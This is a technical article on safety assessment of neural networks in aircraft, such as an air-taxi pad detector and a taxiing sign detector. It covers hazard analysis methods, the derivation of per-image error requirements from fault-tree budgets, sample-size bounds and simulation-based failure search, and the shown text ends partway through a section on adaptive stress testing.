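The poor results at night fit neither of the network-level rows. Night images are in the training data, so the filter should let them through, and nobody has distorted them. Paul and colleagues discuss this kind of error in their text, but their table has no row for it. They regard a wrong answer to a normal but unseen image as acceptable behaviour for a model, but still count it as a failure condition if it can cause one at a higher level. Reviewing the test results by ODD parameter, as in step 4, would have shown that the table needs a row for this error.

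To prevent robustness failures, the team required the training data to include altered images covering all known variations that could affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. This requirement is only as complete as the list of known variations. The system and network requirements also omit the distance from the centreline, though they include the angle to it. Checking each output against the requirements would have caught this omission.

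Paul and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive and that identifying the remaining failure conditions was outside the project's scope. They concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that all of them have been found, although their assurance argument depends on it.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) makes the search for causes less dependent on inspiration. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s. A team combines the properties of each element of a system with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. "Less" can mean too little water in a pipe or too little data in a training set.

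*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and a neural network. The paper applies the method at three levels: the vehicle, the process of developing the network, and the layers inside the network. It also adds guide words, including "invalid", "incomplete" and "incapable", the last for data that nobody can label.

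At the vehicle level, "no action" in the flow from camera to network led to an erratic path. The cause was missing sensor data, and the team suggested acoustic guidance as a backup. The team also identified "misclassification" as a cause at this level, but could not trace it further because training is not part of the vehicle. At the development level, they explained it by "wrong label", meaning that people had labelled training images incorrectly. Inside the network, they found that too few layers, or an unsuitable step for shrinking the image between layers, could lose detail.

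The team therefore found causes at the two lower levels that it had missed at the vehicle level. However, this only compares parts of the same method, which the team did not test against a different one. The new causes are also general. "Too few layers" may explain why a network is inaccurate, but it doesn't help identify a roof that the network will misclassify as a landing pad.

The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable. Qi and colleagues connect causes at different levels through shared guide words, but the connection is lost when two experts choose different words for the same thing.

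HAZOP produces no probabilities, but its results can go into a fault tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods to break a safety target for a whole vehicle down into requirements for its learned components. This fits well with a PSSA, where engineers do the same for conventional parts.

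### Failure modes without parts

A network's weights can't serve as the rows of an FMEA, so adapted versions list the steps by which people build and use the model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the safety standard for road vehicles, concludes that the usual failure analysis still applies to networks because they fail as most software does, by giving an incorrect output for some input. According to the paper, faults in a network's structure, learning algorithm or training set are peculiar to machine learning, but they can only raise the error rate.

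That is right about the kind of failure but leaves out its frequency. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) accounts for frequency with an adapted FMEA. Analysts go through a clinical process step by step and score each failure mode for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection. On the first pass they ignore existing checks so as not to bias the scores. Analysts usually then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, as Shefa and Topcu describe.

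For the pad detector, one row might be "a contractor marks the corner of the pad instead of its centre in one batch of images". Multiplying invented scores of 3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 8 for detection gives a risk priority number of 240. A dead camera might score 2, 7 and 1, which gives 14. The labelling mistake deserves attention first, and a conventional FMEA of the camera would not have included it.

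But the scores can't replace a probability, because the best occurrence score on the medical scale covers everything rarer than 0.01%. That limit is a million times the 10⁻¹⁰ per landing allowed for an undetected wrong position in the example aircraft.

### Unsafe commands

In STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, analysts first define the losses they want to avoid and draw the system as a set of control loops. For each command, they then ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it wrongly or when it isn't needed, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these.

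Engineers need to search for failure conditions starting from unsafe commands as well as from the detector's outputs. Both searches find that a wrong pad position makes "continue the descent" unsafe. The same command is also unsafe if the position is correct but a maintenance worker is standing on the pad. The worker would never appear in the detector's table, because no output of the detector is unacceptable in that case.

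*Safe Architecture Design of Flight Control System for eVTOL* (2023) combines STPA with ARP4761 for an air taxi's flight controls. The designers used a system-level FHA to find risks from failures and STPA to find those from unsafe commands. They then used the results in a PSSA with fault trees to allocate safety requirements and modify the architecture. They claim that the combination deals with both random failures and incorrect control. Following STPA with fault trees makes sense, because fault trees assess the size of a risk and STPA does not.

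STPA can produce more results than anyone has time to examine. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to air-taxi flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome, with help from the British regulator, operators, manufacturers and helicopter pilots. They identified 317 unsafe commands and ranked them, partly by expert judgement. They looked for causes of only the 110 highest-priority commands and found 377 causes. From these they derived 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 distinct, high-priority ones. Existing regulations, policies or procedures did not cover 56 of them.

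Those 56 gaps are useful, but the analysis did not cover the causes of 207 unsafe commands. It also dealt mainly with the organisations around the aircraft, so it does not show how well STPA works on a neural network. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, a version for neural networks that adds control loops ordinary STPA leaves out.

The most direct comparison of STPA with ARP4761 is an MIT report that reworks the wheel-brake example in the 1996 edition. According to *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, the report concluded that STPA found hazards that the ARP4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. One participant pointed out that the comparison was only with a printed example. Ladkin (2014) replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to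 compare methods, but he was wary of generalising from it. His caution seems justified, because the example is meant to teach a procedure and the analysts who reworked it could see what it had already found.

Other comparisons have mixed results. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several studies in which STPA found every cause that the traditional methods had found, and more. They also cite a study of a car's forward-collision system in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. A joint evaluation published by the FAA favoured STPA. It involved experts from EASA, NASA and the UN's aviation agency, among others. According to Elizebeth and colleagues, the experts concluded that STPA can identify interactions and scenarios that current practice does not. None of these results justifies dropping the FMEA of the camera.

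### Scenarios from incident reports

An analyst can also get further suggestions from a language model with little effort. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, built a tool on NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to the aircraft, and may add conditions such as clear skies on final approach. The model returns a set of contributing factors and a short story that connects them. The tool also shows the most similar real reports so the analyst can check the scenario against them.

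The team tested three small models from 2024, with ten outcomes and twenty attempts at each. In the best setting, which gave the model three real reports as examples, 13% of the answers were still invalid, for instance because they had the wrong outcome or a category that did not exist. Additional training on 1,000 reports mostly made the results worse, and in one setting 98% of the answers were invalid. In a second version, an evolutionary algorithm chooses the factors and the language model only writes the story, which removes the invalid combinations.

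To judge realism, the team measured how closely each scenario resembled a real report that the model had not seen. The language model did better than random selection, but not significantly better or worse than older automatic methods. This measure conflicts with the purpose of the search, because a new and important hazard may resemble no earlier report. The team acknowledge this and suggest that expert ratings would help. They did not compare the scenarios with HAZOP or STPA results, so nobody knows whether the tool finds anything those methods miss.

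The second version also gives each scenario a plausibility score, based on how many combinations of its factors have previously occurred with the same outcome. The paper presents two formulas for the score as equal, but they give 1.5 and 0.67 for its own two-factor example. An analyst would have to know which formula the software uses.

For the pad detector, the bigger limitation is the source material. People can only report events they noticed and survived. The reports are also about aircraft with crews, so they can contain little or nothing about a network that mistakes a roof for a pad. They may still suggest combinations of weather, light and traffic that engineers can try on the network. Mascia and colleagues similarly propose that the tool supplies candidates, while qualified analysts decide on severity and on what enters the hazard log.

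### The table for the pad detector

The procedure could produce a table like the one below for the example air taxi. The causes are illustrative, and a real table would have hundreds of rows.

| No. | Output | Cause | Heading | Effect on the aircraft | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | Mechanics fit a new type of lens, and the input filter rejects every image | Sensor change | It climbs away and lands elsewhere by other means | Hazardous |
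| 2 | Absent | Glare hides the markings after a motor failure has left too little power to climb | Other failures | It can neither land safely nor climb away | Catastrophic |
| 3 | Wrong, undetected | Low sun reflects off a wet roof | ODD parameters | It touches down off the pad | Catastrophic |
| 4 | Wrong, undetected | The operator has repainted a pad in colours that are missing from the training images | Data gap | It touches down off the pad | Catastrophic |
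| 5 | Wrong, undetected | A raindrop on the lens distorts one edge of the pad | Image corruption | It touches down off the pad | Catastrophic |
| 6 | Late, undetected | A cooling fault slows the processor | Other failures | It steers by an old position and touches down off the pad | Catastrophic |
| 7 | Frozen, undetected | Fog makes successive images almost identical | ODD parameters | It does not correct its drift and touches down off the pad | Catastrophic |
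| 8 | Oscillating, undetected | Two neighbouring pads match equally well | Data gap | It touches down while swinging and may tip over | Catastrophic |
| 9 | Any of the five | Nobody has found the cause | None | The worst of the above | Catastrophic |

Rows 1 and 2 have the same output but different classes, because the effect depends on what else has gone wrong. A table listing only the detector's behaviour would not show this difference.

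The budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per landing has to apply to all undetected errors in the pad position together, whatever their cause. Dividing it among rows 3 to 8, as engineers would among the parts of a camera, would leave nothing for row 9, whose contribution is unknown. Pai likewise treats a learned component's insufficient performance as a single basic event. Engineers can use the individual rows to decide which images to collect, which conditions to simulate and which limits to put in the ODD.

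Each row has to stay in the table after the engineers have dealt with its cause, because retraining the network to correct another error may bring this one back. Each row therefore needs its own test images, and every new version of the network has to pass the tests for all the rows before it flies.

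## Turning a safety target into a performance requirement for the model

A budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per landing is little help to the people who train the network, who need to know how many of their labelled images it may get wrong. In 2025, Pai published a method for deriving such a number from a fault tree, using the example of a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. His example is much easier than the air taxi's landing, but every step of the calculation is public, including the problematic one.

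### Whether a wrong answer can have a probability

Pai's fault tree treats the network's insufficient performance as a basic event and assigns it a probability, although ARP4761 reserves such probabilities for hardware. The conventional objection is that a probability doesn't apply to a frozen network, because the network isn't random and will misread the same image every time. On this view, a misread image reveals a defect, which engineers should remove instead of estimating how often it will occur.

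Pai answers that the randomness lies in the inputs, because nobody chooses which images the camera will take at the next sign. He adds that fault tree arithmetic works with any probability and doesn't require a failure rate per hour.

This reply is correct, but it applies equally to conventional software. The inputs that trigger a programming mistake also occur with some frequency, yet the guidelines assign no probability to the mistake. The mistakes that developers miss are usually too rare and too well hidden for anyone to estimate how often they will matter.

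The better reason for treating a network differently is that its developers can't remove all its errors, but the errors are common enough to count. The network in Pai's example may miss a sign in one image out of ten, and a few thousand images are enough to measure that. The justification gets weaker as the permitted error rate falls. If a network may be wrong only once in ten billion landings, its developers can't measure the rate any better than the developers of a conventional program could.

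Regulators seem to be moving in Pai's direction. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes linking probability targets to a model's performance metrics, but Pai points out that it doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. An industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, may settle the question. The committees planned to publish it at the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems. Parts of Pai's work have already fed into the committees' discussions.

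### The emergency braking system

The sign warning is one function of an aircraft emergency braking system. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) uses this system to show how a safety assessment could account for a network's low integrity and variable performance. The system's controller can apply the brakes as well as alert the crew, but Pai considers only the alert.

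At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the system has about 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign, during which the network processes twelve images. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 of those metres while the pilot takes three seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s², which leaves about 19 metres for recognition.

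Dmitriev and colleagues classed both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor, which gives a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. In their fault tree, they allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved it because an aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight. Pai states the resulting 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign.

Pai keeps these budgets but corrects the fault tree by counting a missing alert as a malfunction, like a false alert. Dmitriev and colleagues had counted a missing alert as loss of the function. The malfunction can come from the flight warning system, the braking controller or the learned component, and one further event in the tree covers the remaining hardware failures.

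He also includes the final step, which counts the detections in the twelve images, in the learned component, because it only confirms or rejects the network's detections. Dmitriev and colleagues had assigned this step to the braking controller and called its failure a failure to track signs. Under his grouping, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ applies to the network and the counting step together, so the network can miss signs in individual images far more often than that.

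### From twelve images to one

The counting step confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

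C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are misses. For *p* = 0.1, the sum works out as follows:

| Misses among twelve images | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 to 12 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The total reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai leaves some margin by requiring a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image.

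The limit depends heavily on how many detections the counting step requires. The same formula gives a maximum permissible miss rate of 0.083 for seven detections and 0.172 for five. (Pai's figures, which he seems to have read off a chart, are slightly higher at 0.087 and 0.177.) Requiring fewer detections makes the limit easier for the network to meet, but it also allows fewer mistaken detections to trigger a false alert. Pai leaves false alerts for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic. He also assumes that the camera works and that nothing else on the airfield could pass for a "No Entry" sign.

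Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and used a Poisson distribution to derive a permissible miss rate of 0.19. Pai finds their justification weak and notes that they called the binomial distribution more precise. Putting 0.19 into the binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which is twice the limit and equal to the budget before they halved it. The Poisson distribution alone probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because with the same average number of misses it gives 2.5 × 10⁻³, which would have led to a stricter requirement.

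One of Pai's own requirements, a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of twelve images, is hard to make sense of. He calculates the ratio by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by twelve. Three misses in a group exceed it, although the counting step tolerates up to six. A network with exactly a one in ten chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would break the requirement in 11% of groups.

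### From the requirement to a test set

The *p* in the formula is the miss rate over all the sign images that aircraft will encounter in service. Testers can only measure the miss rate on a sample, so they need to know how far the sample rate may differ from *p*.

The generalisation error is the expected loss on new inputs. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, this error equals the failure probability. Pai presents this as a theorem, which lets safety engineers apply existing mathematics on generalisation. For the sign detector, it means the generalisation error must not exceed 0.124, and the miss rate measured in testing must not exceed 0.1.

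Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many test images this takes. For *n* independent samples, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most

δ = 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the 0.024 gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and accepts a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate is off by more than ε. The sample size is then 7.601 / 0.000288 = 26,392.02, so the testers need 26,393 images. If the measured rate is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.112, the probability of missing a sign is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is half the limit.

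Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the error rate is, so it usually requires more data than necessary. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative, which would need only about 6,800 images for the same values. With either method, halving the tolerance ε quadruples the required sample size.

Pai suggests that engineers could also use the formula to choose the size of the training set, but it doesn't work for that in this form. The inequality assumes that the developers chose the model before looking at the samples, but training selects a model that does well on those same samples. A bound for training data would have to account for all the other models that training could have selected.

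### When the images fail together

The step from 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign to 0.1 per image assumes that the misses are independent. But the same camera takes all twelve images within about 1.2 seconds, while the aircraft moves 19 metres. If low sun washes out the sign in the first image, it will probably wash it out in the second too.

In the worst case, all twelve images fail together, so a miss rate of 0.1 per image becomes a miss rate of 0.1 per sign, which is 500 times the limit. In a milder case, it rains during 10% of taxi operations, and the network misses half the images in rain but only 5.6% otherwise. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets the per-image requirement. But in rain it misses at least seven of the twelve images 39% of the time, so the system misses 3.9% of all signs, about 190 times the limit.

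Pai raises this objection himself and accepts that the images are correlated. He replies that engineers may use the binomial model to set the requirements but not to verify that the network meets them. For verification, they have to use realistic, correlated image sequences and check all the requirements, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

This is enough to prevent a bad network from passing. In the rain example, testers who checked complete sequences would find that the system misses far too many signs. But it doesn't support Pai's further claim that his requirements are the minimum needed and represent the tolerable worst case. He argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a network at least as good as the random model will meet the target. However, two networks with the same miss rate per image can differ by a factor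 of 500 or more in how often they miss a sign, so that rate alone can't establish that a network is as good as the random model.

A network can also be safe without meeting the requirement of 0.1. For example, a network might always miss the sign in the five most distant images and always detect it in the seven nearest. It would miss the sign in 42% of images, but the counting step would still confirm every sign.

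The sample size has the same weakness, because Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches to a sign would reach the required number, but they would not be independent. The testers could instead take one image from each of 26,393 separate approaches, but then they might as well record all twelve images each time and count the missed signs directly. At the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, they would expect about five missed signs.

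The 0.1 requirement is therefore a useful goal during training, when developers want a quick measure of progress, but a poor condition for acceptance. Acceptance should depend on the proportion of complete sequences in which the component misses the sign, with separate results for conditions that affect a whole sequence, such as rain and low sun. With a target this mild, collecting enough sequences is laborious but possible.

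### A limit per approach

Engineers can avoid the binomial model by giving the network a limit for the whole operation from the start. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) does this for an autonomous cargo aircraft under development at the American company Xwing. The network finds the runway's corners in a camera image. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, tracks them across images and checks whether the results are plausible.

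In their illustrative hazard assessment, they class failure to detect the runway as major and assign it DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. For a one-hour flight with one approach, this limit allows ten times as many failures as the customary target for a major failure condition. To check whether the network meets the limit, they describe the ODD by parameters such as distance to the runway and angle of approach, and by how often each value occurs. They then simulate images at selected points and estimate the failure probability from the results. A deliberately short simulation run gave an estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. Among other remedies, they suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better.

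Pai's formula combines the frequencies of different conditions into a single *p*. Here they are explicit, so engineers can see where the failures are. But the estimate and the limit don't seem to be in the same units. Each simulated point is one image at one distance and angle, while the limit is for a whole approach, which covers many distances. If 0.58% of the points are failures, the network might fail throughout 0.58% of approaches, or briefly in every approach. Pai at least attempts to convert from images to operations, but that step is missing here.

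The set of real images that Durand and colleagues reserve for certification also shows that many images can represent few independent samples. It contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. Durand and colleagues sensibly keep all images from one landing on the same side of the split between training and certification data, but those images are still not independent of each other.

### Limits for a numerical output

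Pai's sign detector gives a yes-or-no answer, and he leaves networks with numerical outputs for future work. The air taxi's network reports a position, which always has some error. Dalla Corte's master's thesis, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026), written in Turin with Leonardo's helicopter division, sets an error threshold τ for such outputs. An answer counts as a failure if its error is larger than τ, and the exceedance rate is the proportion of test samples that fail. If the test data are representative, this rate estimates the same failure probability that Pai uses.

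The measure would help with the runway-alignment network that Paul and colleagues assessed. The network's average squared error at night could come from errors of about 4 metres in every image or 40 metres in one image out of a hundred. With a threshold of 10 metres, the exceedance rate would be zero in the first case and 1% in the second.

Dalla Corte's example is an advisory system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. Each time it runs, the network uses the last twelve seconds of flight data to predict how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next ten seconds. He derives the error threshold from a navigation standard that permits an error of 0.3 nautical miles. Because latitude and longitude can both be wrong, he divides this by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles, about 370 metres. A misleading prediction counts as a major failure condition.

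The thesis proposes a maximum exceedance rate for each severity class:

| Class | All test data | Weakest groups of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

Here ε is the margin allowed for the difference between the exceedance rates in testing and in service, and the probability that the difference exceeds ε may be at most 0.0001. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point requires about 50,000 independent samples. With that margin, the helicopter system would need an exceedance rate of 4% or less in testing. Dalla Corte offers the last two rows only as an outlook, because EASA's concept paper doesn't yet allow machine learning where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

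He chose these percentages as ambitious but achievable rather than deriving them from the probability targets, and he expects designers to combine them with monitors and backup functions. The customary probability target falls by a factor of 10,000 from major to catastrophic failure conditions, but the maximum exceedance rate falls only by a factor of five. The percentages may work as a minimum standard for training, but an engineer can't put them into a fault tree.

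The separate limit for weak groups is a better idea because it prevents a good average from hiding poor results in rain or at night. However, Dalla Corte applies no margin ε to these groups, which are often small. In his worked example, the group for night flights with visibility below one kilometre has 96 samples and an exceedance rate of 4.8%. At that sample size, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 23 percentage points, so this result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 7.5%.

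In a final chapter, Dalla Corte sketches how to convert the exceedance rate into a probability per flight hour. If the network gives five answers per second, it gives 18,000 in an hour. With an exceedance rate of 5%, at least one bad answer per hour is practically certain. But suppose it takes ten bad answers in a row, lasting two seconds, to cause a failure. His formula for *N* answers and *k* consecutive errors then gives

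(*N*/*k*) · *p*ᵏ = 1,800 × 0.05¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

If consecutive errors are assumed to be independent, a network that is wrong one time in twenty would meet the target for a catastrophic failure condition. Dalla Corte calls this a strong assumption and therefore keeps the conversion out of his main method. He also recommends analysing how errors correlate over time.

### What changes when the failure is catastrophic

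A missed sign is a minor failure condition because the pilots are also looking out for signs. *Case Study*, a set of slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, shows that the DAL of a related sign detector rises as it relies less on the pilot. With the same kind of network at its core, the detector is at DAL D if it only announces signs to the pilot, at DAL C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and at DAL A or B if it supports an aircraft that taxis on its own.

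The assumption of independence has a much larger effect for a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose the air taxi's landing computer also combined twelve images and went wrong only if at least seven gave a wrong position. If the errors were independent, the binomial formula shows that the network could be wrong in 1.4% of images and still meet the budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per landing. If all twelve images always gave wrong positions together, the same network would exceed the budget by a factor of more than 100 million. Even if this happened in only one landing in a million, the failure rate would be 10,000 times the budget.

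Pai's architecture isn't acceptable for this case either, because a single failure must not cause a catastrophic failure condition. His learned component is a single channel, so any failing element disables or corrupts the whole function. He regards this as a conservative starting point because it leaves the network with a strict budget. The air taxi therefore needs an independent check on the pad position, and the network's requirement depends on how good that check is.

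The engineers could derive the requirement for the pad network like this. They first decide how large an error counts as a wrong position, say more than one metre. They then simulate the guidance software to find out how long such an error has to last before the aircraft can no longer correct its path. If the answer is half a second, a single bad image does no harm, but a run of bad images does. Finally, they divide the budget between the network and the check. If the check misses one in a thousand of the network's harmful errors, the network may make such an error in one landing out of ten million:

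10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The resulting requirement might read: "Within the ODD, the reported pad position shall be wrong by more than one metre for longer than half a second in no more than one landing in ten million." This requirement applies to complete landings and doesn't depend on images being independent. Developers can still set a per-image goal for training, but meeting it doesn't show that the network meets the requirement.

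The figure of one in a thousand for the check needs as much evidence as the network's error rate, and that evidence has to come from landings in which the network is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is no help in verifying the network's share, because with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and Pai's δ of 0.001, it would require about 4 × 10¹⁴ independent landings.

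## Searching for failure scenarios in simulation, and how much testing can show

Engineers can verify the landing network's limit of one harmful error in ten million landings with about 30 million test landings, if every one succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality would require far more. No manufacturer will fly 30 million landings before certification, so most of them have to be simulated.

Waiting for rare failures to occur is slow, even in a simulator. A network that meets its limit lands correctly in nearly every run, and engineers can't tell from those runs which roof or which light will cause the next error. They therefore also search deliberately for conditions in which the network fails. Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing, which looks for faults, from testing that assesses reliability. Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions, because a search that produces 500 failures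 in 1,000 runs doesn't mean that half of all landings will fail.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *p* be the probability of a harmful error in one landing. If landings are independent, the probability of *n* landings without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a network with an error rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

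A record of 3/*p* landings without a failure therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below *p*. The table applies this to the example aircraft. The times assume that a computer simulates a 30-second descent in 30 seconds and that each aircraft lands 20 times a day.

| Rate to show, per landing | Landings without an error | Time for 1,000 computers | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
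| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 15 minutes | 15 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 days | 41 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 29 years | 41,000 years |

The last row is the budget for undetected wrong pad positions, which the network would have to meet alone if nothing checked its output. With an independent check that misses one error in a thousand, the network would have to meet only the figure in the middle row, and with a check that misses one in a million, only the figure in the top row.

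Good networks often fail under this rule. A network with a third of the permitted error rate will make at least one error in 63% of such test campaigns. To pass nine times out of ten, a network needs an error rate almost thirty times lower than the limit. Testers who see one error can continue, but they need 4.7/*p* landings in total.

A success rate means little without the number of trials. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares ten safe landings out of ten with 200 out of 200. Both are 100%, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as 26% in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. Jiang and Yang count a simulated landing as safe only if the touchdown position, speeds, pitch angle and leg contact are all within limits. The example aircraft needs a combined criterion like this because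 an oscillating pad position can tip it over even when it lands in the right place.

### The original argument about software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued against relying on tests to demonstrate very low failure rates. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

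Extrapolating from the errors developers fix may not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

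Systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. A program that gets one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The landing network benefits less, even though it works only once per flight, because each test is a whole descent with hundreds of images. Simulating 30 seconds of a 15-minute flight reduces testing time only by a factor of 30. Butler and Finelli warned that systems with fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one.

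*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developers flight-test a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. They use these flights to find problems in the design and test methods, not to demonstrate that the system meets its safety requirements.

### Random and importance sampling

In random sampling, engineers draw the light, weather, wind and approach path according to how often each occurs in service. They simulate the landing, record whether it failed, and repeat. The proportion of failures estimates the failure probability. The zero-failure rule applies directly only to this search method, which works even if nobody knows what might go wrong. But it is also the slowest method, since estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ may require billions of runs.

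Importance sampling speeds this up by simulating suspicious conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the exaggeration. If condition *x* has frequency *p*(*x*) in service and *q*(*x*) in the simulations, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *e*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

As in Pai's formula, *e*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but here the sum runs over the *n* simulated landings.

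Suppose one landing in 10,000 has low sun on a wet roof, and the network fails in 1% of those. That is one failure per million landings. Engineers run 10,000 simulations and give half of them this combination, so each failure in it has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. They see about 50 failures, and 50 × 0.0002/10,000 gives the correct failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per landing.

This estimate is very precise, but it covers only a danger the engineers already suspected. The other 5,000 simulations covered all the remaining conditions and produced no failures, which shows only that the failure rate there is below 6 × 10⁻⁴. An unsuspected danger could therefore cause failures 600 times as often as the suspected one.

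Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, had a computer decide where to look. They tested Xwing's runway detector on images from the flight simulator X-Plane and varied two conditions: the angle of approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They fitted a statistical model to the results so far, which predicted where the detector would miss the runway and how uncertain each prediction was. Each round then added three new images:

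- one from the conditions where the model was most uncertain, with some preference for common conditions
- one from the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one from inside the predicted failure region, again favouring common conditions

After 333 rounds, the detector had missed the runway in 571 of 999 images. Random sampling would have found about six misses. The team then used the fitted model to predict the result at each point of a fine grid and weighted the points by frequency. This gave a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, the same figure Durand and colleagues gave for this detector. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method came within 1% of the true probability.

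The method works well with two conditions. However, the final figure comes from the fitted model, not the detector, so it leaves out any small failure region that none of the 999 images fell in. The grid had 500 steps for each condition, so a grid for ten conditions would have about 10²⁷ points. Moss and colleagues expect that other methods can handle more conditions, and they stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed frequencies.

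A whole descent is harder to search for failures than a single image, because the wind and the sensor errors change from moment to moment. Three disturbances updated ten times a second for 30 seconds give 900 numbers to search over. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a network to choose the next disturbance from the system's current state, which replaces one search over 900 numbers with many small ones. When they tested a controller that balances a pendulum, the pendulum never fell in 200 random runs, but 200 runs with the trained network included falls to both sides.

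### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail. The simulation advances in short steps, and at each step a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a movement of another aircraft. When the run ends, the program receives a score, and over many runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its choices to raise that score. A typical score is

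Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ) + bonus if the run ends in a failure

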